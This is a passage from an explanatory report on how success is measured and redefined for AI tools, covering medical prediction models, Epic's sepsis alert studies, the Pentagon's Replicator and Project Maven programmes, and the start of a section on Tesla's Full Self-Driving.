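| Fudickar and colleagues | Extra data that increase accuracy "in suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients" | The data did not show whether any treatment had worked |

Kernahan and colleagues classify the first two summaries as misabstractions. They judge the back-pain summary simply inaccurate, because the model did not suggest optimal treatments at all.

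These verdicts are a little harsh, because anyone who read either abstract to the end would know that the tool was not ready. In the next sentence of their abstract, Fudickar and colleagues say their models are not accurate enough for clinical use. The depression team reports in its abstract how many patients received a diagnosis and calls for a better outcome label.

Even a perfect model of the Groningen assistants' decisions would only repeat those decisions, including any bad ones. People might miss this problem when accuracy is low, because they might expect a larger dataset or a newer model to fix the tool.

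Kernahan and colleagues acknowledge that three cases cannot show how common the problem is, and all ten papers concerned tools that use text from patient records. They inferred the goals from the papers without interviewing the developers, so their account of why work continued is a reconstruction. All three teams described the problem openly in the body of their papers, and none presented a tool that was ready for patients. These cases are therefore much milder than one in which a company drops a target and stops mentioning it.

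The greater risk is that a hospital or another developer will later rely on the summary when nobody remembers the limitation. Hospitals have adopted other tools, including a widely used sepsis alert, before anyone discovered what they could not do.

### Correct records of the wrong thing

Even complete and accurate records would often not solve these problems, according to *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023). Developers usually measure accuracy by how often a model's predictions match the labels in its data, which record what happened to patients under the care they received. Doctors deciding on treatment usually want to know what would happen if patients all received the same care, or if they received a different treatment. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias.

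His main example comes from the 1990s, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues were predicting which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. Their neural network scored 0.86 on the same scale as the depression model's 0.74. But another program, trained on the same data, learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that followed the prediction could have sent asthma patients home.

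The records of deaths showed no sign of error. The model's score was good evidence that it could predict who would die as long as doctors kept treating asthma patients as a priority, but it was not evidence about who could safely go without that treatment. More data from the same hospital would have contained the same pattern, so it would not have exposed the problem.

For the back-pain tool, Fudickar and colleagues suggest that future studies should include the results of treatment. That would help, but it would show only how each patient did on the treatment they received. Someone who improved after rehabilitation might have improved just as much with an advice leaflet, and patients sent for surgery probably already differ from the rest. To identify the best treatment, researchers would need a randomised trial or well-supported assumptions about those differences.

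Tal argues that a label is only a stand-in for what people want to know, so its accuracy has to include how well it serves that purpose. He is answering the objection that it is unfair to judge a model on imaginary cases because machine learning finds patterns in the world as it is. He compares labels with atomic clocks. Scientists define the second under ideal conditions that no laboratory can achieve, so they estimate how far each clock departs from the ideal and report the uncertainty. He wants developers of medical tools to do something similar, though he concedes that machine learning's methods for this are still at an early stage.

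His argument is strongest when a prediction will change someone's treatment. But a manager estimating how many intensive care beds a hospital will need next winter wants to know what will happen under normal care, so a close match with past records is a reasonable test.

In other cases developers have chosen a poor stand-in, and a better one can remove much of the error. The best-known example is the American care-needs tool that learned from insurance claims. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that the tool was racially biased because it predicted cost instead of illness. Less money was spent on Black patients because they had less access to care, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5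 percent.

Cost had looked like a good substitute for health by some measures of accuracy. The tool's accuracy figures could show how well it predicted spending, but not whether it picked out the sickest patients.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure. They could do this because they had data on patients' chronic conditions, whereas a hospital has no such data on undiagnosed depression.

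## Hospital sepsis alerts and the choice of what counts as success

The three research teams had not used their tools in patient care. Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for patient records, had a sepsis alert running in hundreds of hospitals by 2021. That year, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the alert missed two-thirds of cases. Epic disputed this, and much of the disagreement was about which patients count as having sepsis and when it begins.

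Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says doctors can be certain about sepsis only after the fact. This uncertainty makes an early warning valuable, but also makes it hard to judge whether the warning was right.

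### How the alert works

Epic released the first version of its model in 2018. Every 20 minutes, the software used a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chose the score at which the software would alert staff, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

Sensitivity, which the back-pain study called recall, is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert flags. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged patients who have it. Lowering the alert's threshold catches more cases but usually adds false alarms, and staff who see too many may start to ignore the alert.

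The area under the curve (AUROC) is the same measure used in the depression study, and guessing scores 0.5 on it. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, so the area does not depend on which threshold a hospital picks. This makes it convenient for comparing models, but a nurse cannot use it to work out how many of tonight's alerts will be false.

### Epic's figures and the Michigan test

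*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) records that Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. To calculate it, Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its start from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that hospitals bill in different ways and that clinicians miss some cases. As in the depression study, a sick but undiagnosed patient could count as healthy.

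Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published their test in 2021. They used data from 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Their definition of sepsis was closer to those used by the federal insurance programme Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and about 7 percent of the stays met it. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 18 percent of all patients but only 33 percent of those with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12 percent, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

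Singh said the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently; he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. The difference in definitions may not explain the whole gap, because the model's performance also varied between hospitals. Patel and colleagues include a study of nine other hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Their pooled estimate for the model's first version is 0.65, well below Epic's range.

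Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). It also said they had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

This is a fair answer to the complaint about false alarms, but a higher threshold would not have caught more of the missed cases or changed the AUROC. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range, and *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan's own operations committee chose it for live alerts.

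Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers seem to have reported the same result as a failure. They said the model found only 7 percent of sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, and 183 is about 7 percent of all the sepsis cases in the study. Whether 183 is a lot depends on how much work staff would have done to find them. The model flagged patients in roughly 6,900 stays, so staff would have assessed about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183.

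The company also cited a study of 11,500 patients that linked its system to a 4 percent reduction in deaths from sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Deaths matter far more to a hospital than AUROC, but other changes in care could also have contributed to the reduction.

### Counting only the warnings that came first

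The 2021 test counted scores up to the point when a patient met the definition of sepsis. By then a doctor had often started treatment, and a warning after antibiotics have been given is of little use. Kamran and colleagues therefore scored the first version in three ways, keeping the threshold at 6 and changing only when they stopped counting scores. They used data from 77,582 stays at Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis.

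They treated four kinds of order as signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture to look for bacteria, and a test for lactate, which can rise when organs are short of oxygen.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
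| Before the patient met the definition and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row looks impressive because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. On the strictest test, a patient the model flagged was no more likely to have sepsis than one picked at random. About 5 percent of all stays involved sepsis.

One likely reason for the drop is that the first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. But counting only earlier scores also leaves any model with less information. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used data such as vital signs and age. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which is consistent with its scores partly reflecting doctors' decisions,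 but much of the drop may be because early prediction is hard.

The four orders are also an imperfect sign of what a doctor was thinking. Lactate was the first order in nearly half of the sepsis cases, and a doctor can request that test while still unsure. When Kamran and colleagues ignored the two tests and stopped the count only when antibiotics or fluids were ordered, the AUROC was 0.55, still slightly better than guessing.

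### One set of alerts, two definitions of onset

A hypothetical patient arrives at the hospital with a chest infection. A doctor orders antibiotics at noon, the sepsis alert goes off at 1 o'clock, and the patient's kidneys begin to fail at 3. The alert is two hours early and counts as a success if sepsis begins when organs fail, but it is an hour late if sepsis begins when a doctor first treats it.

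Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis. The alert flags 30 of those 50, along with 150 of the other 950. It flags 10 of the 30 before the doctor's first order, and the other 20 after the order but before any organ fails.

| | Onset at organ failure | Onset at the doctor's first order |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients flagged in time | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 20% |
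| Flagged patients counted | 30 + 150 = 180 | 10 + 150 = 160 |
| Positive predictive value | 30 ÷ 180 = 17% | 10 ÷ 160 = 6% |

The right-hand column leaves out the 20 late alerts, as Kamran and colleagues left out late scores. Both columns cover the same patients, alerts and treatment, yet a salesman could truthfully quote 60 percent and a critic 20 percent.

A hospital that wants to catch sepsis cases its staff miss should use the stricter figure. That figure may be a little too strict, because some of the 20 late alerts could still have led a doctor who was waiting for a test result to act sooner. Neither column shows whether the alerts helped any patient.

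### The revised model

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company had begun work on it in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan paper came out. Epic switched to Sepsis-3, a 2016 international definition that it said had not existed when it developed the first model. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, citing company documents, that the new version relied less on orders for antibiotics and that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

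These changes addressed faults that critics had identified, and Epic confirmed the new definition publicly, so this is much closer to sound revision than to quiet redefinition. But good results for the second version are no reason to trust the first, and many hospitals did not switch. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

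Those figures come from the largest test of the second version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Andrew Wong, the lead author, also led the 2021 study. The new study covered 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new model sent the alerts while the old one calculated scores that were kept hidden.

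The new model had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The researchers then counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, much as Kamran and colleagues had done. The new model's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When it flagged a patient with sepsis in time, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order. This is a substantial improvement, since the first version had failed this kind of test at Michigan.

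False alarms remained common, mainly because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, which had the highest AUROC, about 18 in every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of them, the alert would flag about 11 of the 18, along with 4 percent of the other 982 patients, or about 39 people. Only around one flagged patient in five would have sepsis. Across the four systems, Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

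The results also leave out some of the sickest patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a basic blood count was not yet available, which removed between 10 and 30 percent of sepsis cases. All four systems had trained the model on their own records, so the results do not apply to a hospital that installs it without training it on local records.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local training on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. They first evaluated it in the usual way, using only the highest score from each stay. For patients with sepsis, they counted only scores from the eight hours before sepsis began. The AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one.

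Nurses and doctors cannot use that method, because they do not know in advance when sepsis will begin. So Tuttle and colleagues also went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals silence repeated alerts to interrupt staff less often. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later, more useful ones.

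Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and, with a 12-hour window, found a much better AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85. Local training may explain part of the difference, but the two teams also calculated the AUROC differently. A hospital would need to test its own version in the way its staff will use it.

Sepsis-3 also has weaknesses. Researchers who apply it to hospital records usually look for signs of failing organs together with orders for a culture and antibiotics, so they count a patient whose sepsis nobody treated as not having sepsis. An alert could also prompt the orders that are later used to confirm it, although Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced.

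The definition may also date the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians that used descriptions of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Doctors may be slower on a busy ward, where sepsis is harder to spot than in a tidy case description. But if the survey is roughly right, an alert two hours before the official onset could come well after a good doctor would have acted.

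### When agreement with doctors is the goal

Epic's first definition counted sepsis that clinicians had recognised and dated it from when they acted, so success came close to meaning agreement with doctors.

IBM's Watson for Oncology is a plainer example. IBM developed it with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to recommend cancer treatments. The program was supposed to improve care, but many published studies measured concordance, how often its recommendation matched the choice of a hospital's own doctors. Concordance varied widely between countries and types of cancer, partly because doctors in different places treat the same disease differently.

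Suppose such a program agrees with the doctors on 90 of 100 patients. Those 90 would have received the same treatment without it, so any improvement has to come from the other 10. The program might be right about all 10 or wrong about all 10, and the agreement rate would be 90 percent either way. If the doctors change their minds to follow the program, agreement will rise even when its advice is worse than their original judgment.

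A program's agreement with doctors is more useful evidence if the doctors are leading specialists and the program is for a clinic that has none. Patients there might well benefit from advice that matches an expert's. But the program should then be compared with the clinic's current care, and the researchers would still have to find out whether patients live longer or suffer fewer side effects.

### From prediction to better care

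Predicting what will happen to patients avoids some of these problems, since a model can be right when the doctors are wrong. But a correct prediction does not mean that acting on it will help, as the pneumonia patients with asthma showed. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a New Zealand model that gives one woman an 11 percent risk of cardiovascular disease if she takes blood pressure tablets and 8 percent if she does not. That is no reason for her to stop taking them, since the gap probably reflects past high blood pressure, which isn't among the model's inputs.

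The same researchers point out that using a prediction to choose treatment can make the prediction wrong. With a sepsis alert, this could make a success look like a failure. If a nurse responds to an alert and early antibiotics prevent organ failure, the patient never meets the Sepsis-3 definition, and a researcher scoring the alert would record a false alarm.

An accurate alert can also fail to help if staff ignore it, if they were about to treat the patient anyway, or if treatment comes too late. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the first version did not get antibiotics to sepsis patients any faster. Wong and colleagues say their test of the second version was not designed to measure its effect on deaths.

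The best way to find out whether an alert helps patients is to compare similar patients treated with and without it, preferably assigned at random, and count deaths, complications and unnecessary treatment. Some hospitals have begun to judge Epic's other tools by what happens to patients. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, connected Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, directly to its rapid response teams. The group reported 18 percent lower mortality, according to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026).

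That figure describes the alert and the teams together, so it cannot be attributed to the prediction alone, and it is not evidence about the sepsis model. In the review by Patel and colleagues, the Deterioration Index had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, lower than the new sepsis model achieved at any of its four health systems. The two models predict different things, so their scores are not directly comparable, but a hospital choosing by AUROC alone could easily reject the tool with better evidence of benefit to patients.

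## Military AI: changing what is counted

The same sepsis alerts can look useful or useless, depending on when researchers say sepsis begins. Judgements of the Pentagon's Replicator programme similarly depend on when a drone counts as fielded. The problem with Project Maven, an older Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in images, is instead that its task grew much faster than the public evidence of its accuracy.

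### What Replicator promised

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator in August 2023. According to the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, her goal was to field "attritable, autonomous systems at a scale of multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months. Attritable systems are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. The systems were to operate in several domains, including the air and the sea.

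Hicks wanted to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. As the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains, cheap drones can also drain an enemy's budget. If each drone costs less than the missile needed to shoot it down, the enemy spends more than the drone was worth even when the missile hits.

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, ran the programme on roughly half a billion dollars a year. Officials have confirmed only some of what it bought. The confirmed purchases include two loitering munitions (drones that circle until they have a target, then dive into it), the Switchblade 600 and Altius-600, and two small aircraft, the Ghost-X and the C-100.

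Replicator had a clearer success criterion than most AI projects, with a goal of "multiple thousands" of drones by the end of August 2025. But that could mean 2,000 drones or 9,000. The Pentagon classified the exact number, and The Washington Times (2025) found that even some executives with Replicator contracts did not know it. By contrast, when DARPA's land vehicle fell short in Strategic Computing, anyone could compare its speed with the published target. A year into the programme, Hicks said Replicator was "on track" to meet its original goal by the deadline, according to MeriTalk.

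### Hundreds delivered, thousands on order

T.S. Allen, an army officer who had directed the first phase of Replicator, said at an event in Washington that month that his team had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left a couple of months earlier. He said it had also put thousands more on contract, which were still being produced. He called this "a win and sort of mission accomplished", according to Brookings' transcript of the event, *Replicator and Beyond* (2025).

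Much of the later reporting rests on Allen's account. The Congressional Research Service reported that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by summer 2025, citing one former official and linking to the Brookings event. The Washington Times then quoted the research service. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* provides some other support, mentioning several current and former officials who suggested a similar figure. But Allen's count stopped before the deadline, while deliveries were continuing, so the total at the end of August was probably somewhat higher.

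Whether Replicator met its goal depends on the stage at which a drone counts.

| Stage | What must have happened | Position in mid-2025 | Verdict on "multiple thousands" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On contract | The Pentagon has ordered the drone | Thousands, by Allen's account | Probably met |
| Delivered | A military unit has received it | Hundreds | Missed |
| Ready for use | The unit also has trained operators, maintenance and a plan for using it | No public count | Missed, since this cannot exceed the number delivered |

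Hicks had promised to field the drones, which in ordinary military usage means at least getting them to the people who will use them. Ordering drones does not count as fielding them, and delivering them may not either. *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025) points out that the armed services must also plan training, staffing and facilities before new equipment is fully usable, and that Replicator's organisers did little of this planning with the services before the announcement.

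Allen's favourite example is an army brigade commander who had started with no modern drones, received Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s through Replicator, and found in exercises that they were among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. The brigade was much better armed than before, but a simple count would include its drones as if they were finished products.

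The orders still had value. If the aim was to deter a war over Taiwan later in the decade, thousands of drones arriving in 2026 might deter it almost as well as thousands arriving in 2025. That is a reasonable case for a later deadline, but it does not mean the programme met the original one.

Officials and contractors disagree about why deliveries were slow. Some who spoke to *The Washington Times* blamed the normal purchasing process, and others blamed the choice of new companies whose products were still prototypes. One former official said the Trump administration had treated Replicator as a very low priority. Responsible Statecraft, summarising reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that some systems were unreliable, too expensive or too slow to make, and that some were only concepts when the Pentagon chose them.

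Aditi Kumar, who was deputy head of the Defense Innovation Unit, defended some of these choices at Brookings. The programme combined products ready to scale up with bets on newer ones, because new companies cannot build factories without orders. She accepted that some bets had not succeeded within two years.

### Faster buying as the measure of success

After the deadline, supporters put more emphasis on another result, telling The Washington Times that Replicator had succeeded in its broader mission of changing how the Pentagon buys technology. Doug Beck, who had led the Defense Innovation Unit, said its work had always aimed both to deliver equipment and to help the department learn to do so repeatedly and at larger scale.

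Beck was right that the procurement goal was an original one and was not invented later to excuse a shortfall. In 2023, Hicks said, "The 'replication' isn't just about production," and talked about repeating the method elsewhere. Haley and colleagues list three original goals: thousands of drones, a more active defence industry, and a change in the Pentagon's culture.

There is some evidence that Replicator made progress on procurement. Allen said that it had shown the navy how to buy uncrewed boats from new suppliers, and that the services had become comfortable with a quicker way of inviting commercial bids. Kumar said the programme had created a process to help small companies meet cybersecurity rules.

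But Hicks had attached a number and a date only to the drones. Nobody had said how much faster purchasing should become, or how many later programmes would have to copy the method, so it would be very hard to fail the broader goal. The programme was also fast partly because it bought the Switchblade, which was already in production and in use in Ukraine. To test the method itself, the Pentagon could compare the time from choosing a product to delivering it with the time for similar products bought in the usual way.

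The Pentagon's new leaders gave Replicator much less credit, and in November 2025 they told The Washington Times (2025) that it had not been a template for their own reforms. They described it as one of many cases in which officials had to "go around the existing system", and they wanted to make such workarounds unnecessary. Neither side is neutral, because Beck was defending his own work and the new administration had little reason to praise a programme it inherited from President Biden. Haley and colleagues, who interviewed 29 people, thought it too early to know whether the method would last.

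### Replicator after the deadline

The Pentagon did not announce whether Replicator had met its numerical target. When DefenseScoop asked, an official cited the "successful transition of proven Replicator capabilities" to the services and declined to say more about status, cost or progress. Another official called Replicator a "prototype effort", which is much smaller than a plan to field thousands of weapons.

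The whole portfolio then moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body within US Special Operations Command. A later phase of Replicator, for defending against enemy drones, went to a separate army-led task force. DAWG received $225.9 million for the 2026 financial year. In written testimony to senators, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, the group's director says that DAWG's model works and has shortened development times, but does not say how many systems have been fielded (Marks, 2026).

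At the same hearing, officials described a separate programme called Drone Dominance. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), they were about to order 30,000 small attack drones at $5,000 each, for delivery within five months. The committee's chairman expected 300,000 by 2027. In number, these drones would far exceed what Replicator promised.

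The drones are different, however. Most are small aircraft that a pilot steers using a video feed. Travis Metz, the programme's manager, told the committee that many of them were unsuitable for many missions in the Pacific because of the distances there. Hicks had designed Replicator for that region. Large deliveries would show that American industry can make cheap drones in large numbers, but Drone Dominance could succeed completely without giving Pacific commanders what they had asked for.

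Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG in April 2026, about 240 times its existing budget. Part of the increase came from counting more kinds of work. An official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request would cover all of the department's work on unmanned systems, including training and maintenance. That $53.6 billion depended on a special spending bill. In September, Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’* (2026) reported that the bill looked increasingly unlikely to pass. If it failed, DAWG would be left with $1 billion.

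The Pentagon also kept reorganising. In July it put all unmanned systems under one manager, according to *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (Seapower Magazine, 2026). On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone* (Vincent, 2026) describes as a way to speed up the use of robotic weapons across the armed forces. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The mission quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", with no quantity specified.

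As far as the public can see, this is quiet redefinition, by the definition used for the campus shuttle. The Pentagon has good reasons to hide the number and location of each type of weapon. But Hicks had already told China to expect multiple thousands by August 2025, so saying whether the Pentagon met that target would probably tell an enemy little more. Members of Congress may have heard the answer in classified briefings, although some complained that they had trouble getting information about Replicator.

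### Safety questions behind the original concept

Hicks's announcement was about numbers, but the plan also depended on collaborative autonomy, in which uncrewed systems coordinate with one another without a person directing each one. Kumar said at Brookings that thousands of separate machines would be little help to a commander who had to manage them all. The Pentagon therefore hired seven companies to supply control and coordination software.

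She also said that engineers were still working on groups of identical drones, and that mixed groups were harder. In her view, the technology becomes much more complex above about 30 systems. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary, the *Wall Street Journal* found that the Pentagon had struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them.

A good safety record for single drones would not show that a group of them is safe. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong object. On average, one drone will make this mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the drones share what they see, the others might correct one drone's mistake, or they might all repeat it and attack the same wrong object. Only tests of the whole group can show which is more likely.

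Haley and colleagues found that most American test ranges were built for crewed vehicles, and that the shortage of suitable ones made it harder to check whether Replicator's products met their contracts. The programme also bought software and hardware separately so that it could update one without replacing the other. But this gives each supplier a reason to blame another after an accident, and investigators may struggle to find the cause.

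Only scattered results have become public. Asia Times mentions rudder failures on uncrewed boats and systems that misidentified objects. Without the number of tests, these reports cannot show how often such faults occurred. In September 2026 Marks said that all of DAWG's systems were classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers have fixed the problems.

Much more is public about how Drone Dominance tests its drones. Over two weeks at Fort Benning in Georgia, about 100 military operators flew drones from 25 companies after two hours of training on each type. The operators scored the drones on missions such as hitting a target 10 km away, and on whether they would take them to war. The results are good evidence that soldiers can use the drones, but not evidence about large cooperating groups of drones. The organisers left full-scale signal jamming for a second round planned for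 August.

The results may also go out of date quickly. Metz told senators that suppliers might retrain the AI models in some drones weekly or even nightly. Frequent updates help drones cope with new kinds of jamming, but a test applies only to the version of the software that was tested.

The Pentagon's published policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review some kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service lists Replicator's compliance with the directive as an open question for Congress. Kumar, who had left the Pentagon, thought that working through the directive and deciding where people should exercise judgment would take longer than solving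 the technical problems.

Metz assured the Senate Armed Services Committee that operators of his small drones were "on the loop" all the time. "On the loop" usually means that a person watches and can intervene, while a person "in the loop" must approve each attack. Metz's assurance is easiest to believe when a pilot is steering the drone. It would mean less if one person were watching 50 drones that choose their own routes. At the same hearing, Metz's colleague Owen West said he wanted to add autonomy by the second or third round of the competition.

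Replacing cooperating groups with single, piloted drones would therefore remove some of the hardest safety questions. If autonomy returns later, so will those questions, and a good record with piloted drones will not resolve them.

### Two meanings of accuracy

Allen also predicted at Brookings that as computer chips become cheaper, small drones will almost always be able to hit a tank's track, its weakest point. He added that the human decision to send a drone after a tank would then matter even more.

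In *Algorithmic warfare and the reinvention of accuracy* (2020), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies technology, distinguishes between whether a weapon lands where it was aimed and whether the person or object there was correctly identified as a legitimate target. She argues that military claims of precision often conflate the two, so that better guidance sounds like better judgment about whom to attack.

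Suppose, hypothetically, that a missile hits its aim point 95 percent of the time and that 80 percent of aim points are real enemy vehicles. If the two are independent, 0.95 × 0.80 = 76 percent of missiles hit an enemy vehicle, and 0.95 × 0.20 = 19 percent accurately hit something else. Improving the guidance to 99 percent raises the first figure to about 79 percent and the second to almost 20 percent. Reducing the second figure requires better target identification.

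Even a correct label may not be enough, because software can identify a truck without detecting whether it carries ammunition or families. The laws of war also require commanders to consider nearby civilians, and a test of object recognition does not cover that.

Suchman's main example was Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's first task was to find and label objects such as vehicles and people in that video, for the campaign against Islamic State. Analysts would then decide what the objects meant.

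The best-known public figures on Maven's accuracy come from a February 2024 *Bloomberg* report. Analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

These figures are now out of date, since image recognition has improved a great deal and the system has changed. They were also incomplete when they were published because, like the sensitivity of a sepsis alert, they measure how often the software recognised a tank that was there, but not how often it labelled a tractor as a tank. In a system that helps to choose targets, such false alarms may be more dangerous than missed tanks. The drop in snow also shows how much an overall average depends on the weather in the test images.

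### When the task outgrows the evidence

Maven's managers expanded what their system was used for, whereas Replicator's supporters moved towards a goal they could more easily claim to have met. By early 2024 a version called the Maven Smart System combined drone video with satellite images and other intelligence, and staff could use it to choose targets and send them to the units that would strike them. An official at US Central Command told *Bloomberg* that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024.

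The measure of success also changed. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reports that the system let about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps hoped eventually to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. These figures measure staffing and speed, but not how many of the targets were correctly identified.

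Use of the system had grown again by 2026. Reuters reported in March that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had decided to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget. American forces were then fighting Iran, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said they were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data. Feinberg's decision shows that the Pentagon values the system, and commanders may have seen good classified results. But the decision does not measure the system's accuracy, and the 2024 figures cannot show how accurate it is now, because they come from older software doing a narrower task.

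A safety claim can cover more than a system does after its goal is narrowed, but when the goal expands, the existing evidence no longer covers everything the system does. If Maven mislabelled a vehicle in 2017, an analyst reviewing the video might lose a few minutes. The same error in a list of proposed targets could get someone killed, so an error rate that was acceptable for sorting video may be far too high for choosing targets. The AI researchers Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West have warned against letting AI companies' looser risk thresholds replace the stricter ones that military systems traditionally had to meet.

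The Pentagon's main answer is that people remain in charge, and Cooper said that humans would always make the final decision about what to strike. How much protection this gives depends on whether they have the time and independent information to check the software's suggestions. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

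## Tesla's Full Self-Driving: from driverless car to supervised assistant

Like the Pentagon's assurances about Maven, Tesla's safety figures for Full Self-Driving (FSD), its most advanced driving software, depend on people who can catch the software's mistakes. In 2016 the company promised cars that would not need a driver. Ten years later, anyone using FSD in their own car still had to watch the road and be ready to take over.

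### What Tesla promised in 2016

On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it built would now have the hardware for full self-driving "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver". By this account, Tesla only had to supply the software. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told reporters that the hardware was capable of "Level 5 autonomy", according to The Drive. The university promised the same unlimited level for its campus shuttle.

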